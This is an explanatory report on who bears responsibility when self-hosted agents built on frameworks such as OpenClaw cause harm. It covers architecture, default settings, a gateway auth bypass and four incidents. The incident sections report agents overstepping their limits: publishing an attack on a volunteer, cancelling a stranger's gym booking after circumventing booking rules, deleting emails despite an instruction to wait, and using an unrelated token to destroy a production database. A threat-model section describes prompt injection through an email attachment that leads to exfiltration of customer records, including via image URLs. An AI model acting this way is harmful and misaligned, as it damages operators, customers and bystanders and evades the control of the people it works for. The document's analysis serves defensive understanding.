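# Responsibility for AI agents that individuals and small firms run on open-source frameworks

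## What a self-hosted agent is and who shapes its behaviour

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it take actions such as running commands, sending messages, changing files and using websites. Most people use agents through a company's product, but a self-hosted agent runs on a computer that an individual or small firm owns or rents. That person or firm, the operator, chooses the agent's model, accounts and limits. Many self-hosted agents are persistent. *Building always-on agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes persistent agents as running indefinitely and deciding how and when to act across many sessions. They keep a memory between sessions and can begin a task without a new request.

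Operators rarely write the software. They install an agent framework, a free program that connects a model to tools, accounts, memory and a schedule. Its maintainers are the people or foundation that write and release it. A model provider, usually a company that charges for use, supplies the model. Strangers publish skills, which are add-ons with instructions and code for particular tasks. When the agent harms someone, any of these parties could be responsible, depending first on what each of them controlled.

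### The frameworks in use

In spring 2023, two free programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, ran OpenAI's models in a loop in which the model listed tasks, worked on them and then listed more. They attracted many programmers, who mostly ran them as experiments, starting them by hand and watching them work.

OpenClaw, the framework at the centre of the present debate, began as a weekend project of the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. TechSpot (2026) dates its launch to November 2025, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) dates its first saved code to the same month. Its earlier names included Clawdbot and Moltbot. By 15 February 2026 it was prominent enough for OpenAI to hire Steinberger, as Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced at the time that the project would move to a foundation.

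That foundation now exists as a donation-funded US non-profit with a small paid staff. It releases the software under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. In the announcement, from the summer of 2026, OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new "claws" (its word for agents) a week. That is the project's own figure, and it does not measure how many stay in use. Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially the technical ones, while leading a team inside OpenAI, which is also a major donor to the foundation.

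The latest major version, 2.0, came out on 30 August 2026. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, credits it to 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, and to more than 16,000 proposed code changes, about half of all the changes OpenClaw had ever accepted. Before that, the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, or about three a week. Later releases include OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026). An operator who installed OpenClaw in January and kept it up to date is therefore running largely different software by December, written by hundreds of people.

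*A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) compares OpenClaw with three rivals, Pi, OpenCode and Hermes Agent. All four can read, edit and run code, but only OpenClaw and Hermes add the features of a personal assistant, such as chat connections, personal memory and scheduled wake-ups. Hermes comes from Nous Research, a venture-funded company, and its design is much the same as OpenClaw's. The company's *Gateway Internals* describes a long-running process that connects the agent to more than 20 messaging platforms. The chip maker NVIDIA distributes NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw with stronger isolation.

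### How a message becomes an action

By itself, a language model turns input text into output text and retains no information between calls. The framework supplies everything else. Grootendorst argues that the same model becomes a different agent in each of the four programs, and that the framework may affect the output more than the model does.

Suppose an operator types "check the latest sign-ups" into the chat service Telegram. The message reaches the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that runs continuously and, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, holds the connections to Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and the other chat services. The gateway finds the conversation the message belongs to and runs that conversation's turns one at a time.

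OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes how the framework and the model handle a turn. The framework assembles a prompt from its own base instructions, the text of the skills, the operator's files and the conversation so far. It sends this to the model together with the tools that the settings permit. The model may return an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The model cannot run the command itself, so the framework checks the form of the request, runs the command and passes the result back to the model, which may then make another tool call. The check does not catch a well-formed command that deletes the wrong records. When the model returns its final answer, the gateway delivers it to Telegram and stores the exchange for use in later turns.

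The gateway also accepts connections from control programs, such as a page in the operator's browser. It usually listens on loopback, a network address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Operators who want to connect from another device, such as a phone, may add a reverse proxy. This is a program, such as a public web server, that accepts outside connections and passes them to the gateway. In one OpenClaw mode, the gateway relies on the proxy to identify visitors, so whoever configures the proxy decides who gets in.

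A turn can also start without any message. *Core concepts*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, describes two ways this happens. In a "heartbeat", the agent periodically checks for anything that needs attention and stays silent if it finds nothing. Separate jobs run at fixed times, such as every day at nine. The essay *OpenClaw Architecture* explains an assistant's unsettling phone call at three in the morning as four ordinary steps: the time creates an event, the gateway queues it, the agent runs a turn, and a tool makes the call. Nobody approves the call at that hour, but an existing schedule caused it, and an investigator could in principle find out who set that schedule.

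Much of an agent's behaviour depends on plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes two that the framework loads at the start of every session: AGENTS.md, which holds operating instructions, and SOUL.md, which holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. Hermes also has a SOUL.md, and Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* adds that when the operator mentions facts, the agent saves them to its own memory. An agent that can write files can rewrite its own personality file unless the operator has made the folder read-only. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* reports that the lab's agents install tools they need, fix bugs and document what they learn. After a few months, the instructions may mix the maintainers' template, the operator's edits and the agent's additions, and nobody can easily separate them without a history of changes. A prohibition in SOUL.md works only as far as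 the model follows it, whereas a limit in the framework's code holds whatever the model returns.

### A solo developer's agent

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through one deployment in detail. The developer is hypothetical, but the set-up follows OpenClaw's documented features and default configuration. The developer runs a small online booking platform alone and keeps OpenClaw on a personal workstation. He or she sends the agent instructions over Telegram, such as to find out why a customer gets errors or to put a fix on the test server. A plugin from the OpenClaw community lets the agent read and answer customers' emails. The working folder contains the platform's source code and a file with passwords, including those for the production database, which holds the live records of every customer, booking and invoice. The agent can query that database by running commands,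 and it doesn't ask for confirmation first.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent reads the instructions, looks up other customers' records and sends those records out. This is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in an email, web page or message as an instruction. The attacker needs no technical skill beyond writing a convincing message, and is allowed to use the support address.

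The other scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the model writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". The command is valid and runs. Customers with paid bookings receive cancellations, and the payment software tries to refund them.

Van hamme and colleagues score each scenario by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 3. Harm requires two steps, such as steering the model and then getting data out. They rate the likelihood of each step by its easiest route, and the less likely step sets the likelihood of the scenario. The stolen records score 9 and the mistaken cancellations 6. These scores are expert judgements on a deliberately coarse scale, useful for comparing weaknesses. They do not measure how often either harm happens to real operators, and the paper gives no such rate.

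Control over this agent divides as follows.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic, through a paid interface | How the model is trained, and so how readily it follows hidden instructions; who may use the interface |
| Maintainers | The OpenClaw project | Which tools exist, where they run, the defaults, the warnings, the updates |
| Skill author | The writer of the email plugin | How customers' mail reaches the agent and how replies leave |
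| Hosting company | None, since the agent runs on a workstation | For operators who rent a server: the machine, its outer network, the power to shut it down |
| Operator | The developer | Which parts to combine, which passwords to hand over, who can write to the agent, which limits to switch on, what to ask for |

OpenClaw loads native plugins directly into the gateway process, with no barrier around them, so a plugin author is in a different position from someone who writes an ordinary skill. The same person can also belong to more than one row of the table. Steinberger, for example, works for one model provider and directs a framework that calls models from many providers.

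The operator's row in the table is the longest, but it does not include every protection. The developer can give the agent a read-only database account, which in the paper's analysis eliminates the mistaken cancellation but also leaves the agent unable to cancel anything. Nobody else in the table can take that step. The developer cannot remove the risk from hidden instructions in the same way, because it cannot retrain the model and the plugin exists to read customers' mail. Van hamme and colleagues still rate the likelihood of a successful injection as "high" after adding every other control they consider for that scenario.

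The table leaves out the people who bear the loss. The platform's customers accepted a booking service, and nothing in the example suggests that they agreed to an agent reading their mail and holding the password to their records. Because the platform sells to businesses, the bookings probably name those businesses' own clients, who may never have heard of the developer. An attacker who takes over the agent could write to all of them from an address they trust and ask for their passwords. The loss can also fall on strangers who only use the same website as an agent. In a case that Willison quoted in August 2026, an OpenClaw agent reported cancelling another person's place on an Australian gym's waiting list.

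### A security team's work for one person

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) traces the insecurity of these agents to the combination of untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access to a computer within one loop. The solo developer's agent has all four. Two common safeguards limit an agent's access and autonomy, but OpenClaw ships with both switched off. A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach; one without network access would stop a shell command from uploading the customer records. An approval prompt requires the operator to confirm an action before the agent takes it, so the developer would see the faulty cancellation command and could refuse it.

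Developers need some knowledge of what these safeguards leave open, because even a careful amateur could turn on the sandbox and assume that it was enough. For the stolen records, Van hamme and colleagues find that the sandbox alone does not lower the score. OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email the data to the attacker. It can also hide the data in the web address of an image, which the developer's Telegram program then fetches without a click. The score falls from 9 to 3 only when the developer also restricts the addresses the agent can write to and filters the links in its replies.

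Companies give this work to specialists. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, about the company's coding agent, gives security teams the job of deciding what an agent can access, when a human must approve, which systems it may touch and what records it leaves. For persistent agents used internally, OpenAI combines trusted control services, sandboxing, automatic review, separate identities for agents and monitoring. OpenClaw's recommended hardened configuration includes similar measures, such as scheduled security audits with alarms on the results.

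According to the same OpenClaw page, the defaults suit people who run the software for themselves and none of this requires action from them, although agents "deserve more scrutiny than anything you have installed before". The maintainers describe the default as a "trusted single-operator assistant", which fits an agent that takes in only its operator's words. It fits the solo developer's agent badly because, although that agent has one operator, it reads mail from anyone and holds other people's records. The developer has to notice the difference, choose the safeguards, test them and keep them working through several updates a month, with no colleague to check the result. The question of responsibility is how much of that the developer owes to the customers, and how much the makers of the parts owe to the developer or the customers.

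## Reported incidents with agents run by individuals and small firms

The solo developer and the cancelled bookings are hypothetical, but since February 2026 operators and people harmed by their agents have publicly described real losses. Four of these accounts give enough detail to trace how the operator's request led to the damage. Three involve OpenClaw. The fourth involves a small company that used a commercial coding agent, and it has the firmest evidence because the company and its hosting provider both published their versions of events.

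### The attack on a Matplotlib volunteer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, attacking him by name to shame him into accepting the code.

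In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, which limits the work for volunteers. He had also written up the task as an exercise for newcomers, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The project later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worthwhile, so it would have rejected the code anyway.

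Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its task was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had it set up its own scheduled jobs for finding projects and answering comments. It also kept a blog so the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. The operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a project, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

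The operator denied ordering the attack and said they had not read the post before it appeared. In the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, they wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that they left out a "not".

The operator ran the agent on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own, and the agent used its own accounts. These precautions kept the operator's files and passwords out of its reach. They did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed internet access and a place to publish to do its assigned work. The operator also switched among models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This protected the operator's privacy but made it harder for any provider to notice a problem.

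What the agent could publish depended on its model and its persona file, SOUL.md. The operator's version contained instructions not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". It also described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction to push back when it was right. Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's training, and he considers the file remarkable for being so ordinary.

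The harm fell on Shambaugh. His impression, which is not based on a systematic count, is that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It took the article down, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh points out that he was unusually well prepared because he recognised the author as an agent, already knew how OpenClaw worked, and had time to draft a reply the same day.

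After the agent told its operator about the criticism it was getting, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The agent kept submitting code to other projects until the operator came forward. The operator did not explain why they had left it running for those six days. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the agent's account on the code-hosting site GitHub then became inactive.

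The main uncertainty is whether a person directed the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. His best evidence is the account's GitHub activity, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in. The research and several long posts came too quickly for a person to have produced them, and the prose differs from the operator's. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator could have sent a short message at any time telling the agent to retaliate.

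He bases the 20% on the operator's anonymity, the lack of logs beyond GitHub's, and the possibility that the operator made up the published SOUL.md. People also had motives for staging a spectacle. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, though he suspects opportunists who had no part in the attack. He bases the 5% on how often people pretended to be agents at the time, citing a Tsinghua University estimate that humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. All three figures are the injured party's careful judgement, made without access to the operator's machine.

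Even if the agent acted alone, responsibility for the attack depends partly on who wrote the combative lines in its persona file. Some contain spelling mistakes that point to a human, while others resemble a model's prose. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of human and agent writing. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" was added. OpenClaw's default template includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", which invites the agent to revise the file. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the attack was a foreseeable result of their own configuration. If the agent added them, the maintainers' template also contributed, and the operator was at fault for not checking the file.

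He also argues that the exact scenario hardly matters to the public, because every version shows that personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace. This is a persuasive warning, but the scenario matters a lot for dividing responsibility, because ordering an attack is a different wrong from failing to supervise an agent. If an agent was involved at all, the operator, by their own account, let it publish without review, and they kept it running after they knew what it had published.

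### The Melbourne gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his agent to book a gym class, and that the agent had cancelled a stranger's booking. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which republishes a BBC report, dates the event to April. Andrew ran OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and instructed it over WhatsApp. The agent had already handled his email, his calendar and restaurant bookings.

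When given the gym task, the agent found it could reserve classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, and did so. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, later asked whether it could move him up. The agent answered that it had cancelled the booking of the person in first place and that Andrew was now third.

An AI agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waitlist and could not restore it when its user told it to. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking software checked that requests to book or join a waitlist came from the customer concerned, but it did not check this for cancellations, so the agent could remove the stranger but not add them back. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue.

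Andrew seems not to have received an approval prompt before the cancellation, which was the one irreversible action. He did approve a harmless email later. He had asked the agent to write to the software company about the flaw, and when it sent him the draft, he replied "Yeah, send it". It is unclear whether a setting forced the agent to wait for his approval of the email or the model happened to ask.

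The person who lost their place in the exercise class is known only by a customer number, and nobody appears to have told them what happened. They had no dealings with Andrew, OpenClaw or Anthropic, and the cancellation would have looked to them like an ordinary error in the gym's system.

Many reports describe the agent as acting unasked. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, for instance, writes that Andrew "had never asked it to" remove anyone. He had not asked for the cancellation, but the article omits that he had asked about moving up the queue. The security researcher Florian Roth objected that the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue, so the question invited the agent to find an illegitimate one. Lawrence Bonk of the technology site Engadget took Andrew's side. AI companies advertise agents by having them book things, and Bonk asked whether a customer must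 really tell an agent not to hack anything when making a booking.

Bonk's defence works better for the first request than for the second. According to the BBC, by the time Andrew asked about the waiting list, the agent had already told him that it had got round the gym's limit on advance booking, so he had reason to expect that it would ignore the gym's rules. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, was more precise than most of the press in describing an action that achieved what the user had requested in a way that he "didn't explicitly approve" (ASD, 2026). Whether he could be liable for that action is a separate legal question.

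The reports conflict on whether the cancellation came before or after his question. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and the BBC put it after. The Next Web, citing the ABC, puts it before, as part of the agent's own testing of the booking system. If that is right, his question did not cause the harm, and Roth's criticism is much weaker. The agent's message that he had moved up "already" is consistent with either order. Andrew has the full chat history, which would show which order is correct.

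Almost everything known about the case comes from him. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that many readers distrusted the story because he works for a company that sells AI products. He has since deleted his blog post and declined a BBC interview. The booking company neither confirmed nor contradicted his account, telling the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Other accounts of the case do not independently confirm his. The government notice relies on the ABC's report, and the entry in an international incident monitor, OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), is labelled "AI generated". Dozens of outlets repeated the story within a day, at a time when AI laboratories were disclosing intrusions by their own models during tests.

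Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, did not dispute the account and called the case "pretty fun". He told Information Age that any framework could have produced it, and that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse such behaviour. His answer leaves the protection of strangers largely to the model provider. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, criticised OpenClaw for giving models tools and access "without strong guardrails", but said fragile systems such as the gym's were the greater danger. A check on cancellations would have stopped this agent whatever its model, framework or instructions.

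### A deleted inbox

Sometimes the operator suffers the loss. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", posted on 23 February 2026 that her OpenClaw agent had quickly deleted messages from her inbox. She had told it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but deleted more than 200 emails once she connected it to her main one. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer it was running on.

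Yue blamed context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the framework replaces the older parts with a summary. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may then have gone back to following its instructions from the test inbox.

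Yue's only reported safeguard against deletion was an instruction in the conversation, which the framework dropped when it summarised the conversation. An approval prompt enforced by the framework's code would not have depended on the summary. Yue tested the agent for weeks, which is more than most operators would do, but the test inbox was too small to reveal this fault. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that when she confronted the agent, it apologised and promised that "It won't happen again". Like the original instruction, that promise is only text, so it has an effect only if the framework saves it and the model later follows it.

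The extent of the damage is uncertain. TechBriefly reports completed deletions, the AI Incident Database describes the agent as trying to delete emails, and IBTimes UK calls the episode a near-miss. TechCrunch could not verify what happened, and Yue did not answer its request for comment, although she replied to many people on X. Nobody else is known to have lost anything, so the case bears mainly on what the makers of an agent's parts owe to its operator. It also weakens the assumption that expertise is enough to protect an operator, since Yue directs alignment research and still relied on an instruction that the software could discard.

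### A car-rental software firm's database

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the production database in about nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor is a commercial product, not an open-source framework, and its vendor provides more of the safeguards than OpenClaw's maintainers do. However, any agent that can run commands and read files containing passwords could have failed in the same way.

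In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post written before he knew whether the data could be saved, the founder, Crane, says the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a set of credentials did not match. The agent tried to get past this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, a code that lets a program log in, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage internet domain names, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately.

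The agent ran the command even though Cursor's vendor advertised protection against destructive commands and PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's settings. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A model composes such an answer from the text in its context, which by then included the rules and the outcome, so the answer would sound equally convincing if the command had a different cause.

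The rule that the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. The agent had deleted a storage volume through the hosting company's interface, which the rule, read literally, did not cover. Anyone who relies on written prohibitions has to foresee each kind of damage, and an agent blocked from one action may try another that the rules do not mention.

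The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, rental businesses that now had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He also contacted lawyers. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then recovered the data within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane, according to both men in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The disruption had lasted about 30 hours.

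Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the older interface, through which a program could send the same request, had no such delay. Railway has since added one. The off-site copies it kept for disasters made the recovery possible.

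The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that were available, but concedes that the process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Cooper referred to a "rogue customer AI" with full permissions.

In the post, Crane blames Cursor and Railway at length but says less about PocketOS, which kept a live token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. All three companies may be at fault. A narrower token, a delay on deletion or a separate recent backup would each have prevented or greatly reduced the loss, and the first two depended at least partly on Railway. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed no reply from either, so their accounts of the incident are missing.

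### What case reports can establish

One well-supported case is enough to prove that harm can happen in a particular way. The PocketOS case is well supported because two companies with opposing interests agree that an agent on a routine task found a password and deleted a live database, and that nothing stopped it. Such a case can also show which safeguard was missing. In the Yue and PocketOS cases, the restriction that failed was an instruction to the model, and nothing in the surrounding software enforced it. MJ Rathbun's operator likewise relied on a persona file to govern what the agent published.

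The parties who could have added an effective safeguard differ from case to case. Rathbun's operator could have reviewed posts before publication. The gym's software company could have checked who was cancelling, and OpenClaw's maintainers could have excluded an instruction to wait from summarization. This is evidence against assigning all responsibility to operators in advance. It does not prove that each of these parties failed in a duty, because after almost any accident somebody can name a safeguard that would have prevented it. Judging whether a safeguard was reasonable also requires knowing how much it would hinder ordinary use, which a report of a single incident does not show.

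These stories cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because OpenClaw's weekly count of new agents does not show what the agents do or how many cause damage. Publicity also determines which cases become known. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and Yue's drew attention because of her job. Reports continue to appear, such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* from October 2026, but the steady flow could reflect more agents, more interest from journalists or more dangerous software.

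Reports can overstate or understate the number and severity of incidents. Someone who sells AI products or wants attention may exaggerate, and a count of articles or database entries can include the same event many times. Harms less obvious than a deleted database may go unreported. A customer may never find out, for example, that an agent sent their records to a stranger. The person removed from the gym's waiting list could read about the case without realising that it was about them.

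The causes of these incidents are hard to establish because the logs are private. To reconstruct an agent's decision, an investigator would need the full conversation, the framework's version and settings, the model behind each call, and the history of every instruction file. No operator in the three OpenClaw cases has published all of these records. The PocketOS incident is better documented, mainly because Railway could examine the request its servers received. Shambaugh had only GitHub's public record and had to appeal for the operator to come forward. People harmed by a stranger's agent will often depend, as he did, on the operator for evidence of the operator's own conduct.

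The published accounts do not even establish which approval settings Yue and Andrew were using. Either of them might have disabled a protection, or might not have known that one could be enabled.

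## Default settings, and what internet scans find

A default is the setting in force when the operator changes nothing. If Yue and Andrew never opened OpenClaw's settings, the maintainers decided for them whether the agent would ask before acting. Knowing the defaults therefore helps separate the maintainers' choices from the operator's. OpenClaw's defaults have changed several times in 2026, and some depend on how the operator installed the software, so a claim about "the default" means little without a date and an installation method.

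### Commands without approval prompts

According to OpenClaw's security documentation of May 2026, an agent could run commands on the operator's machine without an approval prompt unless the operator tightened the settings. The maintainers called this default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The sandbox was also optional.

The default in February, when Yue lost her emails, is less clear. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a third-party review of OpenClaw's code, claims that version 2026.2.6-3 required human confirmation by default before the agent used its tools. The review cites lines of code for its claims about network settings but none for this one. Either the maintainers removed the prompt between February and May, or the review was wrong. The default in April, at the time of Andrew's gym booking, is uncertain for the same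 reason. A prompt that covers only shell commands might not have helped him anyway, because an agent can also reach a website through its browser.

The maintainers chose this default because an assistant that wakes on a schedule is of little use if it waits until morning for permission to run each command. The default also relies on trust in the operator, but the solo developer's mistaken cancellations began with an ordinary request from a trusted operator.

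OpenClaw is much stricter about who may instruct the agent. Under the May defaults, a stranger who messages the agent receives a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores the message until the operator approves the sender. OpenClaw's *Security*, from November 2026, describes the same arrangement for most chat services and adds that the agent accepts group messages only from groups on a list. These rules would keep a stranger from instructing the solo developer's agent over Telegram. They don't protect against prompt injection through an email or web page, as the May documentation acknowledges. According to the November page, the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services, which makes it easier for an attacker to get data out with an injected instruction.

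A cautious operator can paste in the "hardened baseline in 60 seconds", a ready-made configuration from the May documentation. It blocks commands, automation and the file tools, so the agent can do little more than exchange messages. The solo developer's agent could then no longer query the database or put a fix on the test server, which is most of what the developer installed it for. The right settings for that business are somewhere between the default and the baseline, and the developer has to work them out. A distributor can do part of this work. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes NVIDIA's NemoClaw as enforcing sandboxing, policies and limits on outgoing traffic in the infrastructure around the agent.

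If an investigator finds that approval prompts were off, the agent probably didn't turn them off itself. According to the May documentation, the agent's built-in settings tool cannot change the two settings that govern command approval. This protection may be incomplete, since an agent that can run any command on the machine might edit the settings file directly.

### Where the gateway listens

A program that accepts network connections listens on one or more addresses. On 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, it accepts connections only from the same machine, while on 0.0.0.0 it accepts them from any network the machine is on. A home router usually blocks connections from outside, but on a rented cloud server, listening on 0.0.0.0 can open the gateway to the whole internet.

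*Beyond the Hype*, published by the security-rating company SecurityScorecard on 9 February 2026, states that OpenClaw listens on 0.0.0.0 "out of the box" and blames this for more than 40,000 exposed instances, meaning installations that answer connections from the public internet. *Known Vulnerabilities*, part of an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, also gives this setting as the root cause and calls it "the old default". If this is correct, an operator who accepted every default on a cloud server became exposed without making any decision, and much of the fault lies with the maintainers.

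By contrast, Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the software listened locally by default at the end of January. According to the report, the documentation recommended that remote operators connect through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted link that leaves the gateway on loopback.

The source code resolves most of the disagreement, because the default depended on how the operator installed the software. The February code review found that version 2026.2.6-3, when installed directly on the computer, used loopback unless the operator chose something else. Many people instead run such software in Docker, which packages a program in a container with its own small network. The project's file for starting the container with Docker Compose selected a mode called "lan", which listens on 0.0.0.0.

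The maintainers had a technical reason for the wider setting, which OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* explains. Inside a container, loopback refers to the container itself, not the computer running it, so a gateway that listens only on loopback can't be reached even from a browser on the operator's own machine. The container image, the package from which Docker starts the program, nevertheless used loopback in early 2026, and the code comment in *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat* warned operators about this problem. By October, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway listened on 0.0.0.0 whenever it detected that it was in a container and the operator had not chosen a setting.

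| Installation method | Default in early 2026 | Default in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on a computer | Loopback | Loopback |
| Container image alone | Loopback | 0.0.0.0, with a login |
| The project's Docker recipe or setup script | 0.0.0.0 | 0.0.0.0, with a login |

SecurityScorecard's statement was therefore right about the Docker recipe but wrong about a direct installation of that week's current version. The review did not examine the code of the older versions that most exposed instances were running, and SecurityScorecard's description may fit those better, according to the review. *Known Vulnerabilities* provides little evidence that older versions had the default SecurityScorecard described, because its sample configuration uses the name "gateway.host" for a setting that OpenClaw's documentation calls "gateway.bind".

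Even in a container, 0.0.0.0 does not automatically put the gateway on the internet. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*, from December 2026, notes that the image by itself opens no port (a numbered entrance for network traffic) on the surrounding computer. The operator or a recipe has to open one. A firewall may then fail to block that port, because Docker routes traffic for its published ports around ordinary firewall rules. OpenClaw documents the problem and supplies replacement rules, but an operator who thinks the port is already blocked has little reason to look for them.

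Many operators exposed their gateways on purpose. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* follows the installation as a new operator would have seen it in early February. The set-up program displayed security warnings, then asked where the gateway should listen. The options included loopback, "lan" and Tailscale, a private network service. Operators who wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere had an obvious reason to pick "lan". Online influencers were also recommending cloud servers, while warning viewers about the lack of guardrails.

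After an operator chose "lan", the browser page first showed an error because the connection was unencrypted, and suggested either Tailscale or a setting called "allowInsecureAuth". Operators in a hurry chose the setting. The gateway then required a password or token, but Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a". An operator who did all this had passed several warnings, so the result is hard to call a default. But the error message named the insecure setting, and the maintainers could have rejected a one-letter password.

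They later closed some of these gaps. By May, "allowInsecureAuth" no longer removed the identity check for remote browsers. By October, the gateway would not start with a blank password or a placeholder from the project's published examples, and the security audit warned about any password shorter than 24 characters. According to Cruz, the first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option to run without any login. But the December documentation lists it again, for trusted loopback set-ups only, and says that the set-up program deliberately does not offer it.

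### How a proxy made strangers look local

Some operators kept the safe loopback setting but still gave strangers access to the gateway by running a reverse proxy, usually a web server such as nginx or Caddy, on the same machine.

The gateway trusted connections from its own machine, on the assumption that anyone who could make one already had access to the computer. When a stranger on the internet contacted the proxy, the proxy forwarded the request to the gateway over a second connection, which came from the machine's own address, 127.0.0.1. The gateway therefore treated the stranger as the operator, and could skip the login and automatically approve the stranger's device. The proxy normally attached a header, a line of extra information, with the stranger's true address, but the gateway ignored it unless the operator had listed the proxy in a setting called "trustedProxies".

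*fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly, 2026) changed this on 26 January. If a request carries forwarding headers and the operator has not listed any trusted proxies, the gateway now treats it as coming from outside and logs a warning, so the stranger has to log in like any other remote visitor. The maintainers have since made the gateway stricter. According to the October documentation, a gateway that uses a password or token rejects requests from an unlisted proxy on the same machine and reports which setting is missing.

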